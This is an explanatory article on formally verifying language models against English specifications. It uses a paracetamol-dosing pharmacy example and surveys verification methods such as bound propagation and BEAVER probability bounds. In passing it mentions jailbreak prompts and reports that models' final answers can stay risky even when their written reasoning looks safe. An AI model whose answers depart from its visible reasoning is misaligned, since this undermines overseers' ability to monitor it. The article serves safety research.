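# Can a language model be formally verified against a specification written in natural language?

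## What does it mean to formally verify a language model?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is a statement of what the system must or must not do. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Language models are a less familiar target. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers tune these weights on huge amounts of text until the network predicts well what comes next. Companies now use such models to answer questions from customers and patients, and people mostly express what they want from the answers in ordinary sentences, such as "answer truthfully" or "do not mislead." Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove that a model meets a specification written this way.

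### The system, the environment and the property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system; a model E of its environment, meaning anything outside the system that can affect it; and a property Φ that the system should have. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the result is no, it typically also outputs a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. If the result is yes, some tools also output a proof that other people can check. Verifiers for neural networks may also stop without a result. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a verifier that never proves anything false but fails to prove some properties that do hold.

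Each input needs an exact form. For Φ, this means a formal semantics, a mathematical rule that determines whether the statement is true of each case. Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defines a formal specification language as a notation, a universe of objects and a precise rule for which objects satisfy which specification. Her simple example is Backus-Naur form, a notation for grammars. Each grammar is a specification, the objects are strings of symbols, and a string satisfies a grammar if the grammar generates it. Two people who apply that rule correctly to the same string will reach the same answer. Wing excludes English from the formal languages because its sentences can have more than one meaning. She also says that a program can be correct only with respect to a given specification.

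When the system is a language model, S is a function on text. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until an end token appears. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text so far. If the software always picks the most probable token, a setting called temperature 0, the same question always gets the same answer. Wu and Hilton (2024) use this setting in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to treat the model as a deterministic function M from inputs to outputs. A question-answering model takes a question x, with any accompanying text, and returns an answer M(x).

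E is then the supply of questions. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that E should contain. Text is easier because every input is a string of tokens, and "every string of 20 tokens" is an exact set. But that set is enormous. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than 10^93 such strings. "Every question that a patient might really ask" is a far smaller set, but nobody has a rule for deciding which strings belong to it.

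### Two forms of claim

A proof about a question-answering model can aim at a universal claim:

> For every question x in a set X, the answer M(x) satisfies Φ.

Or it can aim at a probabilistic claim, which tolerates some failures:

> On questions drawn from a distribution D, the probability of a violation is at most ε.

A distribution D gives each question a probability of coming up, and ε (epsilon) is a small number, say one in a million, that whoever makes the claim fixes in advance. The universal claim is ∀x ∈ X: Φ(x, M(x)), and the probabilistic claim is Pr[Φ(x, M(x)) fails] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D. Φ takes both the question and the answer as inputs because an answer that is fine for one question may be dangerous for another.

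The universal claim is stronger because it implies the probabilistic claim with ε = 0 for every distribution over X, while the probabilistic claim does not imply the universal one. For example, if D gives equal weight to 10^93 questions, a failure probability of one in a trillion still leaves 10^81 questions with bad answers, and a person who searches for those questions is not drawing from D.

When the software picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, one question has many possible answers, so both claims need a small change. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes the question and targets the total probability of all the answers that satisfy Φ. A universal claim then becomes "for every x in X, that total is at least τ", where τ is a threshold close to 1. In a probabilistic claim, the chance of a violation is taken over random draws of both the question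 and the answer.

### How a proof differs from a test

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once because we can reason about a calculation without running it on each one. For example, a network with a single unit might turn a number x into max(0, 2x − 1). For every x between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 is at most 1, so the output is also at most 1. A large network does a great deal of arithmetic of roughly this kind, so a statement about its outputs is a mathematical statement that is true or false whether or not anyone can find a proof.

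Testing means running the model on a sample of questions and checking the answers. One bad answer refutes a universal claim, but Kohli and colleagues stress that no number of good answers establishes one. A sample gives some support to a probabilistic claim, and we can calculate how much with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 acceptable answers to 10,000 questions drawn from D. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 90% for a failure rate of one in 100,000 and 99.999999% for a rate of one in a trillion. A clean run is likely at either rate, so it is almost no help in distinguishing them. The chance of a clean run falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, where n is the number of samples, so this run shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly one in 3,300. To lower that bound to one in 100,000, a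 tester needs about 300,000 clean samples, and to reach one in a trillion, about three trillion. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, says in *Competing with sampling* that estimating a rate of 10^-18 by sampling takes around 10^18 samples.

Failure rates this small matter because models are used so heavily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* considers models that receive billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 violations a day, while a rate of one in a trillion means about one violation every thousand days.

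A sample also supports a bound only for the distribution it came from. Wu and Hilton worry about inputs that are very rare in D but become common when circumstances change, especially when people choose them deliberately. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are one example. A proof of a probabilistic claim has no sampling error, but it also applies only to D, so it has the same weakness. A proof of a universal claim still holds when the distribution changes, provided that X contains the new inputs.

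### A medicine leaflet and two specifications

Suppose a pharmacy puts a question-answering model on its website. Each input consists of the leaflet for a medicine and a patient's question about it, and the leaflet sets a daily maximum of 4,000 mg. The figure is a real one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Acetaminophen*, gives it as the limit over 24 hours for adults and for children of 12 and older who take acetaminophen, the painkiller that people outside the United States call paracetamol, and warns that an overdose can lead to liver failure and death. The pharmacy writes down two requirements:

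- **Specification A:** never state a daily dose above the maximum.
- **Specification B:** never mislead the patient.

Much of specification A is already exact. The maximum is a number with a unit, "above" compares two numbers, and "never" means "for no question in X", once someone has defined X. The phrase "state a daily dose" is less exact. An answer can state a dose without giving a figure in milligrams. *How and when to take paracetamol for adults*, from Britain's National Health Service, gives the same limit as eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. With those tablets, "Take two tablets every four hours" comes to 12 tablets, or 6,000 mg, a day. "Taking 5,000 mg in a day can damage your liver" contains a figure above the maximum, but it is a warning that the pharmacy would want the model to give.

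"The maximum" also needs a definition. In a British leaflet for soluble paracetamol from the manufacturer Accord Healthcare (2023), the limit of eight tablets applies from the age of 16, and a younger group is limited to 500 mg at a time and four doses in 24 hours. The FDA counts the 4,000 mg across all the medicines a person takes, so an answer within the limit for one product may exceed it for a patient who also takes a cold remedy.

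A programmer could replace the loose phrase with the exact rule that the answer contains no number above 4,000 followed by "mg". A computer can apply this milligram rule to any string. The rule is a formalisation of specification A, which means a formal statement that someone offers as a translation of the English. The pharmacy's intended meaning is whatever the people who wrote specification A would count as meeting it, and faithfulness is how closely the formalisation agrees with that meaning. The milligram rule is not very faithful, because it passes the 6,000 mg answer and rejects the warning. A more careful rule could be much more faithful by converting tablets into milligrams and reading the patient's age from the question.

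Little of specification B is exact. "Never" again covers X, and "the patient" is presumably the person asking, but no rule settles which answers mislead. The answer "Adults can take up to 4,000 mg in 24 hours" is true, agrees with the leaflet and meets specification A. But if the patient has mentioned drinking three glasses of wine every evening, most readers would probably call it misleading, because the FDA warns that three or more alcoholic drinks a day can cause severe liver damage in people who take the drug. If the patient has liver disease and has not mentioned it, readers may well disagree about whether the answer misleads. The pharmacy could have the model list every warning in every answer, but then a patient might miss the one that applies to her. Whether an answer misleads depends on the question, what the patient already believes and what she takes away from the reply, and only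 the question is certain to be in the model's input.

Neither specification requires the model to be of any use. A model that answers every question with "Ask your pharmacist" meets specification A perfectly.

### Stating a property and proving it

Doubts about verifying language models often mix the difficulty of stating Φ exactly with the difficulty of proving that a network with billions of weights satisfies it. Seshia and colleagues list formal specification and the computational methods for verification as separate challenges. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on language models that plan and carry out tasks. It also treats obtaining Φ from human requirements and determining whether Φ holds as separate problems, each hard in its own right.

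Stating a property precisely can be hard even when the system is small. If the pharmacy's model were replaced with a list of ten permitted questions and their fixed answers, a computer could check all ten answers against the milligram rule, and that check would be a complete proof. But for specification B, someone would still have to decide whether each answer misleads, and a colleague might decide differently.

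Wu and Hilton's experiments show that proof is difficult even when the property has an exact meaning. Their property was that the model's next token is one particular token. They used networks of one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, and they wanted only to estimate how often the token appears, which is much less than a proof. To learn the true rates, they still had to run 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion) through each network for each of eight kinds of input.

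Progress on one difficulty does not help with the other. Amster and Baker (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that proving a program satisfies its specification does not show that the specification captures what its author meant. Even if someone proved that the pharmacy's model satisfies the milligram rule on every possible question, the model could still tell a patient to take two tablets every four hours. Wadhwa and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own verifier. They write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so each of their evaluations fixes a checker that a computer can run on an answer, and the guarantee is relative to that checker. A faster verifier could tighten the bounds on how often the checker flags an answer, but it would not make the checker a better match for what people mean by harm.

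## Why is a specification in English said to rule verification out?

Wadhwa and colleagues can prove things about a checker, but not about harm itself. Some critics generalise from cases like this and conclude that nobody can verify a model against an English specification at all. Their argument does not depend on the size of the network, so a faster verifier would not answer it. It runs as follows:

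1. A proof of correctness relates two formal objects, a description of the system and a specification, and both need an exact meaning.
2. No rule settles, for every question and every answer, whether the answer is "true" or "not misleading".
3. Any formal replacement for those words either covers less than the English does or relies on a further informal judgement.
4. So what anyone proves is never the English claim.

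The best-known defence of the opening premise is in Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper about nuclear war. Smith pointed out that a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and that people write both. If the two conflict, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. He wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

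One example is a program that factors numbers. Its specification is "Given a number C, produce A and B such that A × B = C." The programmer proves that the program meets it, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, and it will always return 1 and C. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. If she now adds that neither A nor B may be 1, −1 and −14 still meet it. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would probably fix the specification, though she would still have to decide what the program should do with primes. Critics claim that a specification in English would always need further corrections.

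### Four sources of trouble

English words are hard to turn into exact rules for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Take the pharmacy's specification A, which forbids the model to state a daily dose above the maximum. "Daily" is ambiguous because it could mean a calendar day or any period of 24 hours. Suppose the model tells a patient to take two 500 mg tablets at 11 am, 3 pm, 7 pm and 11 pm on Monday, and again at 3 am and 7 am on Tuesday. Monday's total is 4,000 mg, which is within the limit, but the total for the 24 hours from 11 am on Monday is 6,000 mg, which exceeds it. The FDA and the NHS both set their limits over 24 hours, so the pharmacy can remove this ambiguity by choosing that reading.

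Vagueness is different, because a vague word can have a single meaning and still have no sharp boundary. Suppose an accurate answer includes the warning about alcohol. Nobody would say the answer misleads if the warning is the second sentence, and most people would if it is the two-hundredth, but there is no particular sentence at which the answer starts to mislead. A programmer can require the warning to appear within the first five sentences, but that number is her own choice, since nothing in specification B supports five over four or six.

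Whether an answer is acceptable also often depends on context. "Yes, you can take two more tablets" is harmless to an adult who has taken two since yesterday and dangerous to one who has taken eight. A rule can use that number if the patient included it in her question. Otherwise, whether the answer misleads her depends on information that is available to neither the model nor the rule.

Finally, "true" refers to facts outside the text. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum after the pharmacy has uploaded its leaflet. An answer that repeats the old figure agrees with the model's input but is false. No rule that uses only the leaflet, the question and the answer can detect this. The pharmacy could connect the rule to a database of current limits, but a proof would then show only that the answers agree with the database, and someone would still have to make sure that the database is right.

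The main problem with "Answer truthfully" is that it refers to outside facts. "Do not mislead" has this problem to a lesser extent, since a true answer can mislead, but it is also vague and depends heavily on context.

### Repairing the milligram rule

Attempts to repair the milligram rule show why critics expect every formal replacement to fail. The rule rejects only numbers above 4,000 before "mg", so it allows "Take nine 500 mg tablets a day", a total of 4,500 mg.

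The programmer can repair this by multiplying the number of tablets by their strength. But then "Take nine tablets a day" passes, because the answer leaves out the strength. If she takes the strength from the leaflet, "Take one tablet every two hours" still passes, although it is also over the limit. If she adds a calculation for intervals, "Take twice the dose on the packet" still passes. None of these repairs stops the rule from rejecting correct warnings.

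The programmer can fix all of these failures formally, so her problem so far is that her rule covers less than the English. Now suppose the model writes "Keep taking them until the pain stops," which contains no quantity. One reader will say that this answer permits any dose and so clearly breaches specification A, while another will say that it states no dose. The programmer can't settle the disagreement by grammar or arithmetic. She has to ask the pharmacy what it meant, and the pharmacy may never have thought about it. She could extend the rule to answers that "imply" a dose above the maximum, but then someone has to judge what an answer implies, which is the further informal judgement in the argument's third premise.

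Smith found the same problem in a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer asks for a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power and a manufacturing cost below $100. These terms allow a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that throws objects across the kitchen. They also exclude a good refrigerator if the customer puts a running toaster inside. Such contracts work between people because both sides read them with common sense, which Smith thought impossible to write down in full.

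### Who holds the argument, and how strongly

By 2018, researchers who wanted guarantees about the worst-case behaviour of AI systems considered the lack of a specification a more serious problem than the size of the networks. Even those who hoped to use verification thought this problem seemed at first to rule it out, but they looked for ways round it, such as using a slow model of a human overseer as the specification. Sceptics replied that people cannot write down a good specification of what they want from an AI, so verification would fail unless developers combined it with other methods. They also pointed out that most verification techniques assume the specification can be consulted quickly and without limit, while human judgement is slow and expensive.

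Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They write that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI "never lies" should run only versions that provably obey that requirement, but they do not explain how to state the requirement formally. They also put off specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with properties that are easier to write down, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

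Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing verified code into four steps: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They call the last two the really hard ones. That is plausible for credentials but seems wrong for "never lies", because nobody can begin the proof until someone has decided what counts as a lie. They also expect that verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy. A network like the pharmacy's could still propose actions under their scheme, but it would have to prove that each one was safe.

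Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, rejects the idea that strong guarantees of this kind are coming soon. He argues mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is a chatbot whose developer wants to prove that its answers cannot spread misinformation. A user might post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer does not know whose minds to model. The property may also not be easy to define, since a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

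Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, and Dickson considers this kind of work worth continuing. But their proof covered only faults inside the software, not the landing itself. People who replied to his essay accepted many of his specific points but disputed his conclusion. One objection was that he had attacked the most extravagant version of the proposals, when their supporters had also suggested narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a fair reply about DNA, because biologists can list the forbidden sequences, but it does not help with specification B because nobody can list the misleading answers.

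Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a milder version of the argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties that people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says that the gaps between them cause substantial difficulty for every formal method. Some researchers propose to prove that an AI system is safe relative to a model of the world and a safety specification. He replies that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. He says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several, but thinks some papers claim too much for it.

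### The older dispute over program verification

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had written that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it in a given environment. Fetzer (1988), a philosopher, replied in *Program Verification* that this confuses algorithms with running programs. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical process will turn out. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

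Ten researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, sent the journal an angry letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that the field did not aim at an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. In a response printed with the letter, Fetzer denied that he had called verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. In a later online exchange, he said he had always accepted that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

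In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) thought that much of the quarrel over program verification came from mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A proof is about the model, and it tells us about the real machine to the extent that the model fits. Engineers accept this whenever they use mathematics, and Barwise thought that mathematical models of computers fit better than most.

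Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy (1989), a prominent defender of verification, came close to that view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, where he gave the field's goal as "to eliminate testing the program on cases".

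Fetzer's objection has a modern counterpart for language models. Computer chips round the numbers in a network's calculations, and Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof which treats them as exact real numbers will be irrelevant to the network that actually runs. This would be a problem even if the specification were perfectly formal, so the argument about English needs Smith's objection, which is about the gap between a formal specification and what people wanted.

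Smith's own example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in 1960 because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. He saw no reason to think a proof of correctness would have exposed the problem, because the designers had left the moon out of their model of the world. This objection has held up better than Fetzer's. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", according to a blog post by egdaylight.

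### What the argument establishes

The argument is right that nobody can formally prove that a model meets a specification written in English. A proof can establish that a model M satisfies a formal property Φ. To conclude that M meets the English specification, the pharmacy also needs the claim that every answer satisfying Φ meets that specification. People have to support this claim informally, by reading Φ, trying it on examples and asking whoever wrote the specification what they meant.

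But that separate claim is weaker than full faithfulness, because Φ can be stricter than the English. Suppose the pharmacy requires every answer about doses to be a word-for-word copy of the leaflet's dosage section, which a computer can easily check. If that section contains no dose above the maximum, every answer that passes meets specification A. The rule is a poor translation because it forbids thousands of acceptable answers, but the English claim still follows from it. The argument's third premise leaves out rules like this. Such rules make the model less useful, since a patient who asks whether nine tablets is too many will get a page of text instead of a "yes". They also work less well for specification B, because the copied section could mislead a patient whose safe dose is lower for a reason it does not mention.

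The premise that no rule settles every case also needs qualification. If questions and answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs of them, and a table with a verdict for each pair would be a formal specification. The table would have far too many rows for anyone to write out, and the pharmacy would not know which verdict to enter in vague cases. But for clear cases a suitable rule exists in the mathematical sense, even though nobody has it in a usable form. How closely a shorter rule could match the table is an open question that people can investigate.

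The argument also does not show that a proof about a stand-in is worthless. All verified software starts from somebody's informal wishes, including seL4, a verified operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). If an informal starting point made a proof worthless, the proof of seL4 would be worthless too. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the seL4 developers still test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. They also test its speed, the parts that the proof assumes are correct, and how it works with other software. People therefore still have to check the specification against their intentions, but Paulson says the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code.

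Smith agreed that such proofs are very useful. Trying to construct one forces programmers to make their assumptions explicit, and they often find mistakes along the way. McCarthy accepted that a formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted, and suggested writing redundant specifications. For example, the pharmacy could add a second rule that every number in an answer must also appear in the leaflet. "Take nine 500 mg tablets a day" passes the milligram rule but would fail this one, unless the leaflet contained a nine.

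### Why question answering is harder than sorting or compiling

If every specification has this problem, critics of English specifications need to explain why it is worse for language models. Part of the answer is the size of the specification. A sorting routine has to return a list that is in the right order and contains the same items as the original. A programmer who forgets the second condition will accept a routine that always returns an empty list, but a colleague can spot the omission in a minute. With both conditions, the specification covers almost everything people want from a sorting routine except speed.

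A compiler, which translates programs from one programming language into another, is far more complicated, but its specification can be exact because both languages are formal. As McCarthy explains, a proof about a compiler uses definitions of the semantics of both languages to show that the original program and its translation carry out corresponding computations. The pharmacy's model receives and returns English, which has no such definition.

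Specifications also differ in whether they relate a program's inputs to its outputs or concern the effects of those outputs in the world. McCarthy called these illocutionary and perlocutionary specifications, borrowing the terms from the philosophy of language. For a program that helps run an airport control tower, an illocutionary specification might require it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this is a mathematical question. A perlocutionary specification might require that the aircraft land safely. This also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey, so a proof needs a mathematical theory of all of them.

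A compiler's specification is illocutionary, and so is most of specification A. Specification B is perlocutionary, because misleading someone means causing her to believe something false. To prove that the model never misleads patients, a verifier would need a theory of what patients conclude from what they read. Barwise thought that a good model of a computer's user might have to include her beliefs, desires and physical abilities. He wrote that modelling the solar system would be easy by comparison.

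The range of subjects a specification covers also matters. Smith thought that formal models work best where people have already clearly defined the relevant objects and relationships, as in a warehouse inventory. He noted that telephone companies could model lines and connections impressively well, but that modelling the content of the conversations would be impossible. Question answering deals with that kind of content. The pharmacy's case is easier because it can compare most answers with a leaflet, but for a general assistant, "answer truthfully" covers every subject anyone might ask about.

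All this makes the stand-in harder to check. Developers of ordinary verified software can read their specification and compare it with what they want, although Smith warned that specifications tend to be extremely complex and as prone to errors as programs. A formal account of "misleading" that worked for most questions would have to contain a great deal of information about language, medicine and people, and might be as large as the model. The pharmacy's staff could not check it by reading it, so they would have to test it on examples, much as they would test the model.

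## What has been proved about language models when the specification is formal?

If the pharmacy settled for a rule that a computer can apply, such as the milligram rule, whether its model obeys the rule would be a purely mathematical question. Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind about language models, but so far each covers either a small network or a narrow set of inputs and outputs.

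### Bounding one unit, then many

Many verifiers for neural networks use bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input and works out a range for every later value in the network. For example, a unit might compute y = max(0, 2a − b), where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Then 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0, so 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. The maximum replaces negative values with 0, so y lies between 0 and 2.

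The range is exact for this unit, but errors appear as soon as another layer combines values that depend on each other. Suppose the next layer computes z = y − 2a. Both y and 2a lie in [0, 2], so bound propagation puts z in [−2, 2]. But z always lies in [−1, 0], because y is never more than 2a. The calculated range is four times too wide because the method treats y and a as independent. It allows y to be 2 while a is 0, for example, although y is 2 only when a is 1. If the specification requires that z is never positive, this method can't prove that the requirement holds, even though it does.

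Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and usually widens them again. Large language models have dozens of layers, and Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) report in *NLP Verification* that simple interval bounds typically cannot certify anything useful about networks with more than about ten.

Verifiers can get a tighter bound by limiting y with a straight line instead of a fixed number. As the inner value runs from −1 to 2, y never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends, so y ≤ ⅔(2a − b + 1). Subtracting 2a gives z ≤ ⅔(1 − a − b), which is at most ⅔. This bound is much closer to the true maximum of 0, but it still does not prove the property, and it takes more computation.

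An exact verifier splits the problem into cases. If 2a − b is at least 0, then y = 2a − b and z = −b. Otherwise y = 0 and z = −2a. In both cases z can't be positive, so the property holds. One unit gives two cases, but a network with n such units can have up to 2^n combinations. With 100 units, that is more than 10^30. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one. According to Casadio and colleagues, one of the best, α-β-CROWN, can handle some image networks with around ten million weights.

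Probably no exact verifier can avoid this growth for every network. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. These operations compute "and" and "not", so a network can compute any formula of propositional logic. An exact verifier that can always tell whether such a network's output ever reaches 1 can therefore also tell whether any formula can be made true, which is called the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of this problem quickly, and most experts believe that none exists. A particular trained network may still be much easier to verify than the hardest networks.

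### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

Finding out how a network works can make it easier to verify. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. "The largest of the four" has an exact meaning, so the team could concentrate on the proof. They wanted a guaranteed minimum for each model's accuracy when all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) lists are equally likely, which is a probabilistic claim with a uniform distribution D.

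The simplest proof runs the model on every list. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it takes about 140 trillion (2^47) arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64.

The team then examined the models' parameters to learn how they do the task. Attention, a part of the transformer, sets how much weight each item in the input gets. In these models, it gives each number roughly 3.4 times the weight of the number one lower, so 50 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 40. The model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the list has almost no effect.

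Because the model works this way, the team could prove a bound by considering only lists with at most three different numbers and assuming the worst-case order. That proof takes about 34 million (2^25) operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. Running every list would take four million times as many operations. Proofs that relied on more of the mechanism needed only about two million operations, but the best of these guaranteed about 70%, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

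The guarantees fell because the explanation of the mechanism left out small, irregular components of the weights that look like noise. These components have little effect on the output, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, and this worst case grows quickly as it passes through the network. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs. It is a serious obstacle for larger models, which have far more components whose errors can combine. These results also depend on a detailed account of how a model does a single task, and nobody has a comparable account of how a large model answers a question about paracetamol.

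### Following the texts a model could write

Verifiers can also work with the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token instead of its weights. These probabilities define a tree of possible texts, which a computer can explore with model checking, an established technique for examining the states that a system can reach. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that does this. PCTL is a formal language for statements such as "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%."

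The full tree is too big to explore, so LLMCHECKER follows only a limited number of the most probable tokens at each step. This made it practical to check properties of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. But the proof covers only a restricted version of the model that can never choose an unlikely token. If the pharmacy's model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply with a dangerous phrase, the restricted tree may leave that reply out.

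Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, deal with this by tracking the probability they discard. They studied a four-layer transformer, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans how to manufacture a part. It reads six features of the part, such as its geometry and surface finish, and writes a sequence of operations, such as milling and grinding. One specification requires each sequence to begin with exactly one operation that gives the part its basic shape, followed by any operations that remove material, with finishing operations last.

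For each part, their program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It adds the probability of the remaining tokens, and of texts that become too improbable or too long, to a total for unexplored texts. Suppose the finished plans that meet the specification have a combined probability of 0.88, and the unexplored texts have 0.09. The true probability that the model writes a correctly ordered plan is then between 0.88, if none of the unexplored texts would meet the specification, and 0.97, if all of them would. The other 0.03 belongs to texts that the program has found to break a rule.

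The planning model scored 100% on its test set after training on 15% of the data, but the test recorded only the plan that the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. Spieker and colleagues found that this version of the model gave more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which it could write if the software picked tokens at random. Some of these plans may be good, but in versions trained on less data, the most probable plan that the test did not record broke the ordering rule.

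This model also has unusually few possible inputs. Its six features allow only 7,840 different parts, so a verifier could check every one and prove a claim about all plans.

The same team applied their method to a model that writes molecules as strings of characters and has a vocabulary about 50 times larger. They used a separate chemistry program to decide whether each finished string describes a valid molecule, so the certified probability is only as reliable as that program.

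### Bounds for models with billions of weights

Wadhwa and colleagues use similar accounting on much larger models. Their verifier, BEAVER, works on one prompt at a time and uses a checker that passes or fails any finished reply. It starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of a passing reply. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is a complete reply, BEAVER runs the checker.

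Suppose a patient asks the pharmacy's model how many tablets she can take. After a while, the finished replies that pass the milligram rule have a total probability of 0.70, those that fail have 0.05, and the texts that BEAVER has not resolved have the remaining 0.25. The probability of a passing reply is between 0.70 and 0.95. The pharmacy can stop at any point and still have correct bounds, or it can continue and narrow them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that build the tree one text at a time, exploring the most probable texts first uses the fewest runs of the model.

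The tests covered five models that anyone can download, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. One checker looked for any of 3,294 real email addresses to detect leaks of personal information. Another searched code for patterns that often make it insecure. The checker for toxic language used Detoxify, a neural network that scores text, and failed any reply that scored 0.5 or more.

Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions designed to provoke a bad reply. The researchers called a prompt "safe" if they could prove the model passes at least 90% of the time, and "risky" if they could prove it passes less often than that. On the toxicity task, 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, one was safe, and 20 were undecided. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, 54 were risky and 142 were safe. Because the prompts were adversarial, these results are weak evidence of how the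 models respond to ordinary users.

Each prompt took about two minutes. Drawing replies at random and adding up the probabilities of the different ones also gives valid bounds, but the same replies tend to recur, and repeats add no information. With the same budget, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on the toxicity task as random sampling did.

The method can also check whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may read it to judge whether the model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues collected chains of reasoning in which two such models had drafted code that passed the security checker. They could prove that the final answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

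As of late 2026, Llama-3.3-70B appears to be the largest language model with published sound bounds of this kind. Toxicity is arguably the richest property, since it is closest to what people would ask for in ordinary English. It is also the hardest to inspect, because although Detoxify gives every text an exact score, and so gives the property a formal semantics, nobody can read a definition of "toxic" from the network's weights. BEAVER would also work with a language model as the checker, if the model always gave the same verdict on the same text.

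These results are impressive for networks of this size, but they fall far short of what the pharmacy needs. Replies were limited to 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the other two. "Adults can take up to 4,000 mg in 24 hours" would fit, but an answer that also explained the risks of alcohol and liver disease probably would not. Longer replies take more computation because the number of plausible texts grows so quickly with length. The threshold for "safe" is also very loose, since it allows a model to fail one time in ten. A stricter threshold would require BEAVER to resolve much more of the tree, including the rare replies that take the most computation to find.

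The larger problem is that each bound covers a single prompt. If the pharmacy runs its model at temperature 0, each prompt has only one reply, which anyone can check by running the model once. The only difficulty is then the number of possible questions. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a sample and calculate a statistical bound. They report with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the email task are risky. Sampling works well for showing that a model is bad. But even if all 300 prompts in a sample had been safe, the researchers could have concluded only that fewer than about 1% of prompts in the distribution are risky.

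### One meaning, many wordings

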